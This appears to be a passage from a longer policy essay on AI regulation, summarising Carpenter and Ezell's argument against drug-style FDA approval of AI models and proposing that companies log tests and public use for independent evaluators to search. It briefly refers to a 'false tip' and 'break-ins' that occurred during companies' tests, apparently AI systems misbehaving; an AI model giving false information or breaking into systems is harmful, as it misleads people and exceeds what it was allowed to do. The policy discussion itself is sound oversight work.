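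In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell raise several objections to approving AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. A drug is a defined product with a stated use, but customers can adapt a model and connect it to other software, so it is hard to say what a regulator would be approving. The possible harms are also much less certain than a drug's side effects, and many companies share responsibility for the result. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, and suggest that better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation could make it more workable.

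Very few of the AI devices that the FDA has cleared have evidence on patient outcomes, which is another reason to doubt the value of approval. Approval also comes too late for some of the faults described here. The false tip and the break-ins happened during companies' tests, which a rule about products on sale would not cover. Requiring companies to log both tests and public use, and to let independent evaluators search the logs, would cover those incidents without a regulator first having to define every use of the model.
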